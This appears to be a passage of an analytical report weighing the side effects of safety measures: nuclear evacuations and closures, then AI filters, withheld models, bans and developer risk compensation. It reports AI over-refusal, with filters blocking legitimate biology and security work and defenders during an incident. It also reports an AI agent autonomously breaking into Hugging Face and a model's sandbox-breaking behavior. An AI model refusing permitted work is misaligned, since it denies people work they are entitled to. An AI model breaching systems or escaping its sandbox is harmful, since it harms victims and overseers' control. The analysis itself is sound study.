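The Japanese government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the Fukushima plant to leave. Hospitals had no plan for this. *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* (Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 patients from three hospitals died immediately after the evacuation and 17 more within three months.

Officials told people between 20 and 30 kilometres from the plant to stay indoors, but many care homes ran short of staff and supplies and evacuated anyway. Five nursing homes in the city of Minamisoma moved 328 residents, 75 of whom had died by the end of the year, according to *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals near the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant*. Some of the 75 would have died that year even without the evacuation.

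*Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?* (Murakami and colleagues, 2015) compared the two risks for 191 residents and 184 staff of three homes. The residents lost a total of 11,000 days of life because of the hurried evacuation, about 58 each. If everyone had instead stayed and received 100 millisieverts of radiation, a high dose for the public, residents and staff together would have lost 5,800 days. If they had left in an orderly way three months later, they would have lost 27 days to radiation.

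So for these homes, the evacuation did about twice as much harm as even the high dose would have done. But Matsumoto and colleagues point out that residents cannot always stay after an earthquake has damaged the building and the roads. A home that cannot get food or nurses has to move its residents, whatever the radiation level.

The Cato Institute's *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a summary of the study by Neidell and colleagues, attributes 1,232 deaths to the evacuation as a whole and projects 130 from radiation. The evacuation figure is uncertain because local committees decide which deaths count as "disaster-related" without uniform standards, and they review a death only if the family applies.

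These 1,232 deaths count against the evacuation, but they also support closing reactors, because another accident would lead to similar deaths. Better evacuation plans would therefore weaken the case for a shutdown by reducing such deaths.

### How likely would an accident have to be?

Jarvis and colleagues calculated how high the risk of an accident would have to be for Germany's closures to break even. They assumed the closures would reduce nuclear output for 21 years, from 2011 to 2032. At $12 billion a year, the total cost is about $250 billion. The highest estimate they cite for the cost of the Fukushima accident is $750 billion over forty years. The closures would therefore break even if they removed a one-in-three chance of an accident of that size.

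For comparison, they cite an estimate that the world has a 50 per cent chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors. If German reactors were about as safe as the average, the chance of such an accident there over 21 years was between 0.4 and 1 per cent. The table repeats the calculation with the lower costs from the final version of the study, converted at $1.13 to the euro. Its last row assumes the costs stopped after 12 years because cleaner power had replaced the coal.

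| Yearly cost of the closures | Years of cost | Break-even chance of an accident in 21 years |
|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | 21 | 33% |
| €8 billion | 21 | 25% |
| €3 billion | 21 | 10% |
| €3 billion | 12 | 5% |

Even in the last row, the risk would have to be at least five times the estimate. Alternatively, with a 1 per cent chance, the accident would have to cost about $4 trillion, roughly what the German economy produces in a year.

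The results also depend heavily on the value placed on each life. Jarvis and colleagues counted every death at the full $7.9 million, whereas He and Tanaka counted only the remaining years of life, which made an older person's death worth about a sixth of the standard amount. Air pollution also kills mostly older people. Applying He and Tanaka's method to the German study would lower its first estimate from $12.2 billion to about $5 billion a year, and the break-even chance from 33 to about 14 per cent.

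The closures look much worse when only deaths are counted. Suppose they caused only 300 deaths a year for 12 years, a total of 3,600. An accident with a 1 per cent chance of happening would have to kill about 360,000 people for its expected deaths to match that total. The World Health Organization's best-known estimate for Chernobyl, the worst accident so far, is about 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. On any of these figures, the German closures caused more deaths than they could be expected to prevent, so a defence of them has to rest on losses other than deaths.

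An accident also forces people from their homes and makes land unusable, losses the $750 billion is meant to cover. Nuclear waste is another cost, though closing a reactor only prevents new waste. Jarvis and colleagues cite estimates of €1 to €4 per thousand kilowatt-hours for accidents and waste together. When they assumed $30 per thousand kilowatt-hours, about ten times a typical figure, the benefit of the closures came to $2 billion a year, still below the €3 billion at the bottom of their final range.

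A better defence of the shutdowns is that nobody knows the true risk. Only Chernobyl and Fukushima have been rated at the top of the international scale for nuclear accidents, and two events are too few for a reliable estimate of how often such accidents happen. The first eight reactors that Germany closed after Fukushima were also among its oldest. Wind blew much of Fukushima's fallout over the Pacific, while an accident in the middle of Europe could contaminate several countries.

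People also pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, as when they buy insurance. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn for environmental and climate policy* points out that no liability insurance was prepared for accidents like Chernobyl and Fukushima. Paying five times the expected loss to avoid an uninsurable disaster would be cautious but not absurd. The first row of the table implies paying at least 33 times the expected loss, which is much harder to defend.

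The calculation for Japan is closer in money, though not in lives. He and Tanaka value the lost years of life at $10.3 billion a year, which equals the expected annual cost of one $750 billion accident every 73 years. Fukushima came after about 45 years of commercial nuclear power in Japan, but one accident is weak evidence of the long-run rate, and the $10.3 billion leaves out the cost of imported fuel. The 7,710 deaths a year equal the toll of nearly six Fukushima accidents. A short shutdown for inspections was easier to justify than one that lasted years, because in the first months after the tsunami nobody could be sure that other Japanese plants did not share Fukushima's weaknesses.

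### Did the closures speed up renewable energy?

*German energy transition* also argues that the closures led Germany to build wind and solar power faster, which made both cheaper worldwide. On this view, the closures did not raise carbon emissions at all.

Germany raised its target for renewable electricity in 2020 from 30 to 35 per cent after deciding to close its reactors. Jarvis and colleagues tested the assumption that the closures caused all of that increase, or about 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year by the end of the period. This lowered their estimate of the cost of air pollution only from $8.7 billion to $7.6 billion, which still implies about 960 deaths a year. They did not count any effect on prices in other countries. Much of the new renewable capacity would probably have been built anyway, because Germany guaranteed renewable producers an above-market price whether or not its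 reactors were running.

More recent data are more favourable to the phase-out. *Nuclear phase-out* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) compares Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other European countries with nuclear power. Before the closures, the average's emissions had moved like Germany's. For about six years afterwards, the real Germany emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than the synthetic one. The gap then narrowed, and by 2023 it had closed.

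This suggests that the extra pollution was temporary, which is the reason for the last row of the table. The closures may still have been doing harm, however, because Germany was building renewables faster than the comparison countries. If it had also kept its reactors, those renewables could have replaced coal instead of nuclear power. Loiacono and colleagues cite another study with a synthetic Germany, which used total emissions up to 2019 and found a lasting increase.

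Newer estimates of the death toll are higher. Brussels Signal's *Former German finance minister claims nuclear phase-out has not harmed the country* (2026) cites an Anthropocene Institute report that estimates 19,200 deaths over the past decade. At the rate in Jarvis and colleagues' first estimate, the total would be about 11,000. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a revised report by the campaign group WePlanet, gives 24,000. The two reports are probably versions of the same calculation, since their figures for mercury, cadmium and lead are identical. Their costs for the extra carbon dioxide, at €78 a tonne, are €57 billion and €74 billion respectively, equivalent to about 730 and 950 million tonnes.

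Both come to about 26 deaths per million tonnes, and Jarvis and colleagues' first estimate comes to about 30. The reports' and the study's estimates of how deadly the extra fossil fuel was are therefore fairly close, and they differ mainly in how much of it the reactors would have replaced. That depends on what else Germany would have built or closed, which can't be determined from pollution measurements.

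### The substitute decides the toll

Hard coal supplied a little over half of the electricity that replaced Germany's reactors but caused about 80 per cent of the resulting deaths. It caused roughly 31 deaths per billion kilowatt-hours, compared with about 9 for all the other replacements together. The second figure is somewhat too low because it leaves out pollution from the foreign power stations that supplied the extra imports.

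The number of deaths caused by closing reactors depends partly on which fuels replace them. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study* reports a Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate that closing every American reactor could cause 5,200 deaths in a year if coal, gas and oil replaced them. American reactors produce nearly 800 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so this is about 7 deaths per billion kilowatt-hours, a third of the German average of 21. The studies' different models may partly explain the gap, but gas also supplies a much larger share of electricity in the United States than in Germany, and it pollutes the air far less than coal.

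Of the substitutes for nuclear power, using less electricity appears to have been the deadliest. Japan saved about 84 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If this caused 7,710 deaths, the rate was about 92 deaths per billion kilowatt-hours saved, three times the rate for German hard coal. The comparison is rough because the countries and methods differ, but it suggests that burning more coal might have killed fewer people than persuading elderly people to turn off their air conditioners.

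Both governments could have reduced the harm while keeping their restrictions on nuclear power. Germany could have closed its reactors later, when more wind and solar power was ready to replace them. Japan could have told people over 65 to keep their homes cool and asked everyone else to save a little more electricity. Younger adults suffered more heatstroke during the energy-saving campaigns, but He and Tanaka found no measurable rise in their deaths.

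## Limits on AI users: refusals, withheld models and bans

When an AI system refuses a request, the user can choose whether to give up, do the work by hand or turn to another system, unlike electricity customers after a reactor closes.

Restrictive AI measures limit what an AI system will do, who may use it or whether it is released. Some aim to prevent catastrophes by stopping people from using AI to make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, either of which could devastate a whole society. Other online restrictions address everyday harm. Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023 to protect personal data, and many American states require websites with adult content to check visitors' ages. These cases show how people respond when they lose access to something online, but they can't show whether a limit prevents catastrophes.

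Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, object to treating catastrophic harms as the special concern of AI safety. They argue that every effort to reduce harm should be judged on its merits. Weighing a measure's benefits against its harms does this.

### How a filter comes to block harmless requests

In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, an AI model with safety filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The filters are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a filter flags a request, a less capable model answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

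Over-refusal is the refusal of a legitimate request because it resembles a dangerous one. It happens because a filter can act only on how a request looks, and harmless requests often look like dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the germ they want to protect people from. Research on a dangerous substance can also lead to a useful drug, as when work on snake venom led to the blood-pressure drug captopril. Someone planning an attack can disguise a request as ordinary research, so a filter can't catch that person without also blocking some real researchers.

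If dangerous requests are rare enough, most of the requests blocked by even a very accurate filter will be legitimate. Suppose an AI company receives a billion requests a day, of which one in a million, or 1,000, are dangerous. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, it blocks about a million legitimate requests a day. Even if it catches every dangerous request, only about one block in 1,000 is correct. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million.

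As the filter gets stricter, it blocks more legitimate requests for each extra dangerous one it catches. Suppose it misses 100 of the 1,000 dangerous requests, and the company can cut that to 10 by accepting a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The filter then catches 90 more dangerous requests a day but blocks nine million more legitimate ones, or 100,000 for each extra catch.

False alarms also fall mostly on the same people. Someone who asks for recipes and help with letters may never see one. If the filter wrongly flags 5 per cent of a biologist's requests and she makes 50 a day, she has a 92 per cent chance of at least one block on any given day.

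### How often the filters fire

According to Anthropic, Fable 5's filters fired in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions at launch. This figure is an average across all users and includes both correct blocks and false alarms. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the AI education site DeepLearning.AI, reports results from two outside testers. On Artificial Analysis's general index, the model fell back to its weaker substitute on about 8 per cent of tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

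Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including many it knew to be harmless. In August it retrained the biology filter with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which reduced biology blocks by about 85 per cent in its tests. Questions about symptoms or lab results then mostly went through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design did not.

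Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released in November, produced about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent. If there were few blocks of any other kind, cybersecurity accounted for about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks. Anthropic says the new filters are as robust as the old ones. If so, much of the earlier over-refusal came from crude filters and was not needed for safety. Most biology research remains blocked, however.

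*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early test of such filters, also found more false alarms on expert questions. The false-alarm rate was 1.5 per cent on a set of easier chemistry questions and 26 per cent on a set written for experts. Larger filters generally raised fewer false alarms and were just as hard to defeat.

Models can also refuse requests themselves, without a separate filter. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three of Anthropic's models handled biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless.

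| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 refused far fewer harmless sequences than Sonnet 5 but nearly as many toxins, and the small difference on toxins could be due to chance. A model that is better at distinguishing toxins from harmless sequences can therefore avoid much of the over-refusal. Haiku 4.5 did not refuse any sequences, including the toxins.

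Developers don't always manage to block more misuse without also blocking more legitimate use. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 very rarely refuses legitimate requests on more ordinary sensitive topics. Over-refusal is worst in the fields where the filters guard against catastrophe, because dangerous and useful work are hardest to tell apart there.

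### What defenders lose

In July 2026 an AI agent, acting without human direction, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's security team wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried leading models run by other companies, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run, on Hugging Face's own computers. With AI, the analysis took hours rather than the usual days.

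Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) later reported that the breach had involved OpenAI models. Whatever safeguards those models had did not prevent the attack, and the safeguards on other hosted models hindered the defence.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do freely, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, but added that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. The incident shows that over-refusal can hurt defenders during an attack. It can't show how often this happens, and there would be no comparable story about an attack that a safeguard prevented.

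Some developers also withhold their strongest models from the public. Anthropic offers the model behind Fable under a second name, Mythos, with some safeguards lifted. At first, only a small group of security and infrastructure organisations could use Mythos. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can now apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

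One of Anthropic's tests gives a rough idea of what defenders without access are missing. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of 1,829 software flaws that others had already published. Opus 5.5, a less capable model, found 81.3 per cent with its safeguards off. A defender limited to the weaker model would miss about 150 more of these flaws, and probably more with the safeguards on. But an attacker limited to the weaker model would miss them too. Whether withholding the stronger model helps depends on whether defenders with access can fix the flaws before attackers find them by other means.

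In June 2026 the American government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had found a way past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access, including for the approved defenders, and later restored it.

### Safety instructions that backfired in a simulation

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) describes a different kind of side effect, which he calls "alignment backfire". He ran 1,584 simulated conversations among groups of AI agents. In the first experiment, he varied how many of the ten agents in each group were instructed to behave safely and ethically. He then scored each group on "collective pathology", his index of harmful group behaviour.

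Giving more agents safety instructions reduced harmful behaviour by about 1.8 standard deviations in English but increased it by about 0.8 in Japanese. Across 16 languages, the instructions reduced harmful behaviour in eight and had no effect or increased it in the other eight. When Fukui repeated part of the work with three families of models, the benefit in English appeared in all three, but the harm in Japanese did not.

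Fukui compares his results to risk homeostasis, but the comparison is weak. No user took more risk because the agents had safety instructions. If the effect is real, it is closer to an engineering side effect, since the instruction changed what the agents wrote. The Japanese result in the first experiment was barely statistically significant and depended on the model. These experiments are a good reason to test safeguards in more than one language, but they did not test filters that block requests or how people respond to such filters.

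### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from 1 April 2023. Economists could compare software developers in Italy with those in neighbouring countries because GitHub, where programmers store and share code, records their public work by the minute.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) covers about 8,000 developers. Among those who belonged to an organisation, the chance of publishing a new software version on a given day fell from about 2.4 to 1.2 per cent in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. The fall could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points, and other measures of output did not change significantly.

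Italians also looked for ways round the block. On the first working day, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index. The rise faded over the next three days and averaged about 21 points for the week. Use of one type of connection to the anonymity network Tor rose by about 9 per cent, while use of the standard type hardly changed.

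*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced their first version, covered more than 36,000 developers. It found that the ban had no overall effect on output, though developers closed fewer reported problems. Less experienced developers did slightly more work, and project owners accepted more of it, perhaps because these developers had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

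Both versions covered only a few days of the ban. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. Without ChatGPT, Italian developers produced 6.4 per cent less, a loss of a little over one working day's output in four weeks. Beginners' productivity fell most, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. The longer study is probably the better guide to lasting effects, because developers may work for more than four days before getting stuck on a problem that ChatGPT would have solved.

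The 6.4 per cent loss also suggests that many developers did not get round the ban, since those who kept using ChatGPT had no reason to produce less. If half kept access and worked as before, the others' output must have fallen by about 13 per cent. Many employers prohibit VPNs on work computers. Developers could also switch legally to other AI tools, including GitHub's own coding assistant.

Bonabi and colleagues concluded that switching and VPNs probably had little effect on their results. Italy's ban therefore caused a burst of interest in evasion but still had some effect on ordinary users, though people who want help with a weapon would presumably try harder to get around it.

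### Where people go when a website is blocked

Age checks on adult websites offer a longer record of substitution. By January 2026, 25 American states had laws in force requiring these checks, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), and the Supreme Court had upheld one of the laws in June 2025. Pornhub's owner blocked its sites in several states to avoid checking ages (*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, 2026).

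*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) compared searches in states with and without age-verification laws. Within three months, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by about 51 per cent. Searches for the largest site that ignored the laws had risen by about 48 per cent, and searches for VPNs by about 24 per cent.

These percentages have different bases. If the two sites were equally popular beforehand, the second gained 94 per cent as many searches as the first lost, but if the second was half as popular, it gained only 47 per cent as many. Search data also can't separate adults from children. Adults who disliked showing identification may have done most of the switching, so the laws could have protected children better than the totals suggest.

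Still, much of the traffic apparently moved to a site with fewer rules, and the worry is that AI users would do the same. Character.AI, a chatbot company, has limited what minors can do on its service, and school districts announced bans on AI in 2026. A drop in use of the restricted tools would not show that these measures worked without data on what young people used instead.

Evasion can also lead to further restrictions. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) reports that lawmakers in some places are discussing bans on VPNs to make age checks effective. Many employees need VPNs to connect to their employer's network, so a ban would also hinder people who aren't trying to reach adult websites.

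### How good is the substitute for a blocked model?

Someone whom an AI filter blocks can try to defeat it or switch to another model. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's filters without finding a general way past them, although the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made some progress towards one. Switching may therefore be easier. How much protection this costs depends on how many dangerous users switch and how much the other model helps them:

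offset fraction = share who switch × (help from the substitute ÷ help from the blocked model)

Suppose the blocked model would have raised an attacker's chance of success by 4 percentage points and an open-weight model raises it by half as much, 2 points. If 80 per cent of attackers switch to the open model, the offset fraction is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. With the same share switching, the offset fraction would be 0.8 if the open model were equally good at the task and zero if it couldn't help at all.

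In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Closed models run only on computers their developers control. Three months earlier, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, compared with six to ten months for open models in most of 2025. Epoch AI found that the gap in general AI abilities averaged four months from January to May 2026.

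Open models are also cheap. A long simulated attack on a company network cost AISI about $85 with either of two older closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Safeguards hardly impeded AISI's tests of the open models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it.

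Models less capable than the newest ones can still do damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes, which developers had published but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. For tasks like this, a filter on a closed model mainly inconveniences people who obey the rules. Sacks's argument is strongest for these tasks, but it does not extend to tasks that only the newest closed models can do.

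A filter on the newest models therefore delays attackers' access to similar capabilities, by about half a year in cybersecurity. AISI calls this a preparation period, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems. Anthropic first gave selected defenders a Mythos model in April 2026. If open models stayed six or seven months behind, attackers could expect an open equivalent in about October or November. AISI warned, however, that its results do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large advance that closed models made that April.

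A delay of half a year can matter, because attackers can no longer use a software flaw that defenders fix in that time, whatever model they have later. Biology has fewer permanent fixes because the human body can't be patched like software, so a delay there is worth less unless governments use it to improve vaccines, screening and other defences.

Switching to an open model has another disadvantage for public safety. A company can notice suspicious patterns of requests on its own service and ban the user, but nobody can do that when the model runs on a private computer. But a legitimate user may benefit from the switch. Hugging Face pointed out that none of the attacker's data, or the passwords it contained, left its systems.

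### Do visible safeguards make users careless?

Users might also respond to safeguards by checking an AI system's answers less carefully. This would be risk compensation, unlike the side effects and substitution described so far.

By Hedlund's conditions, filters that block help with weapons should cause little risk compensation. Most users never see the filter work, because more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions at launch involved no block. The filter also doesn't make a user's own task safer. It protects the public from a few malicious people, so a user who understands it has no reason to trust a tax calculation more than before.

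People may misunderstand what "safe" refers to. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use", meaning safe from serious misuse, but a customer could easily take this to mean that its answers are reliable. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers contain an error, and users who check an answer always find it. If they check half of the answers, they miss errors in 5 per cent of all answers. If the word "safe" leads them to check only 40 per cent, they miss errors in 6 per cent. Everyday harm then rises by a fifth, although the filter prevents as many catastrophes as before.

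In the closest well-known experiment, Pennycook and colleagues (*The Implied Truth Effect*, 2020) showed people true and false news headlines and asked which they would consider sharing. When no headlines carried warnings, people were willing to share 29.8 per cent of the false ones. When some false headlines carried a warning, people were willing to share 16.1 per cent of those, but 36.2 per cent of the false headlines without one. People apparently took a missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the story.

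If half of the false headlines carry warnings, this response cancels about 47 per cent of the benefit (6.4 ÷ 13.7). If only a quarter carry them and the effect on each headline stays the same, the increase outweighs the benefit, because three false headlines go unmarked for every one that gets a warning. When Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified, people no longer gave unmarked headlines the benefit of the doubt.

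An AI system that visibly flags a few of its answers could have the same effect on the rest. But people probably respond less to a weapons filter than to a headline warning, because the filter concerns misuse rather than truth.

People check AI output poorly even when it carries no safety label. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. Users overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time and tended to prefer ChatGPT for its thorough answers. A confident style may discourage checking more than a safeguard does.

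### Small costs and a large catastrophe

Developers defend broad filters by arguing that most blocks do little harm, while the harm they might prevent is enormous. A blocked Fable user still gets an answer from another capable model. Anthropic also argues that the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the filters. Even with a filter that blocked all of biology, the release gave most people access to a model they would not have had during that time.

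The earlier example of a million wrongly blocked requests a day can test this argument. If each block takes ten minutes of the user's time, worth $5, the yearly cost is about $1.8 billion. A disaster that kills a million people would cost $7.9 trillion at the value per life used in the German nuclear study. The filter is then worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of such a disaster by more than about 1 in 4,300. If a block takes one minute, a reduction of about 1 in 43,000 is enough. Substitution increases the reduction needed: with an offset fraction of 0.4 and ten minutes lost per block, it is about 1 in 2,600 before subtracting the effect of users switching models.

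Nobody can measure changes in risk that small, and tests of what the models can do give only indirect evidence. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biological scenarios. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model saved experts a lot of time but did not give them a plan likely to work. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's next danger threshold, but doubted that this kind of test would give warning before a later model crossed it.

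The weak point in the developers' argument is the assumption that every block does little harm. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 made parts of its own experts' drug-design work around ten times faster, and Fable's filters block drug design, among other tasks. If those blocks delayed new treatments enough to cause 1,000 deaths a year, they would add $7.9 billion to the yearly cost, and the filters would have to lower the chance of disaster by about 1 in 800 to be worthwhile. Blocking a few thousand researchers could therefore do more harm than delaying millions of users by ten minutes each.

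Those researchers are also the easiest users to exempt, since a laboratory can prove its identity. If verification exempts most of them, the remaining false alarms fall mainly on people whose requests are less valuable. Verification works less well in an emergency, because a hospital that has never applied for access can't wait for approval while an intruder is inside its network.

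## How AI developers respond to better safeguards

Most users never notice an AI company's safeguards, but the company knows how good they are, and it decides how strong a model to build and who may use it. A safeguard that makes a disaster less likely may therefore lead the company to build a stronger model or release one more widely. Anthropic says its filters allowed it to release Fable 5 when it did. The disasters at issue would harm a whole society, and some theorists have human extinction in mind.

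### Wider release and everyday harm

Suppose a company first offers a model only to vetted organisations, which make 10 million requests a day. One answer in 100,000 does some ordinary damage, such as deleting a file or giving bad medical advice, so the model gives 100 harmful answers a day. The company then opens the model to everyone because it has better safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks, and requests rise to a billion a day. At the same error rate, the model now gives 10,000 harmful answers a day.

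The increase is smaller if people would otherwise have used an older model. If 90 per cent of the 990 million new requests would have gone to an older model with the same error rate, only the other 99 million add harm, about 990 harmful answers a day. If the older model's error rate were twice as high, the release would prevent about 7,900 harmful answers a day on balance. Greater use therefore adds everyday harm only to the extent that the use is new, and that new use also adds benefits.

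The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of faked intimate images, and that companies have weaker incentives to reduce harms that are spread out or hard to trace. Companies have more reason to prevent a catastrophe that would ruin them too.

### Trammell's model

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a model of how a developer responds to safety work that others have already done. The developer chooses its system's capability, C, measured by how much the developer gains from the system if nothing goes wrong. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work, so more capability lowers the chance and more safety work raises it.

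The developer's payoff is 0 if the catastrophe happens and C + k if it doesn't, where k is the value of life without the system. The developer therefore maximises its expected payoff:

exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S and raises the payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k). The developer adds capability until the two rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is less than k, even the first increase lowers the chance of survival proportionally more than it raises the payoff, so the developer stays at C = 0, the highest level that carries no risk.

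The table shows the results when k is 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a cap of 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability, no cap | Chance of survival, no cap | Capability, cap of 3 | Chance of survival, cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

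Without a cap, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. If capability stayed at 1, raising S from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of survival from 0.61 to 0.78. But the developer responds by raising capability to 3, so the chance falls to 0.47 instead. The safety work clearly backfires, with an offset fraction of about 1.8.

The developer still gains, because its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9. Peltzman's driver also gained by trading his extra safety for faster driving. But everyone else also faces the greater danger, and may value the system less than the developer does.

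Whether more safety work backfires depends on k. Doubling the safety work makes the developer double C + k. When k is 1, capability has to more than double (from 1 to 3, for example), so it grows faster than the safety work and the chance of survival falls. When k is 0, meaning that the developer considers life without the system as bad as the catastrophe, capability grows in proportion to safety work. The chance of survival then stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does, as risk homeostasis would predict. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if the developer considers life without the system even worse than the catastrophe.

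These results follow from the formulas, and Trammell did not claim that they describe real AI companies. They are useful mainly for showing that a rational developer who judges the risk correctly can still respond to a safeguard by taking enough extra risk to more than cancel its benefit.

### Why the cap matters

With capability capped at 3, the developer reaches the cap when S is 4. After that it cannot respond to better safeguards by adding capability, so each improvement raises the chance of survival by as much as an engineer would predict. At S = 6 the chance is back to 0.61, its value at S = 2.

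The cap can be a law, but it can also be the point at which more capability, or more reckless use, would bring no further gain. Trammell's example is aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now. Early safety improvements therefore led to more flying and more crashes. But an airline gains almost nothing by flying recklessly, so later improvements mostly made flights safer. A racing driver can win by going slightly faster, which may be why NASCAR drivers did compensate.

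Heroin use, for example, is far below its cap. Heroin kills fewer people than alcohol, partly because its danger keeps most people from using it. Trammell suggests that if heroin became as safe as alcohol, so many more people might use it that it would eventually kill more than alcohol does now. Predicting the offset for AI therefore requires knowing how much more developers would do if they did not fear a catastrophe.

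### Were developers holding back?

An early objection to applying the model to AI was that developers in 2024 were hardly holding back. If they were already building the most capable systems their money and computer chips allowed, they were at the cap, and better safeguards could only help. Trammell largely agreed about the present, but expected safety concerns to hold developers back more as systems became more valuable and dangerous.

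By August 2026, OpenAI had slowed work on a new model, Astra, because it could not rule out "critical" cyberattack abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called it possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company's new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of monitored work.

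OpenAI also tied its return to normal speed to better safeguards. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires it to sufficiently reduce the risks of models with "high" capabilities before release, and to do so during development as well for "critical" capabilities. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted a large training run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Astra came out in September, with its strongest cyber abilities limited to selected testers. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its requirements slow releases but give it "greater confidence to safely move forward".

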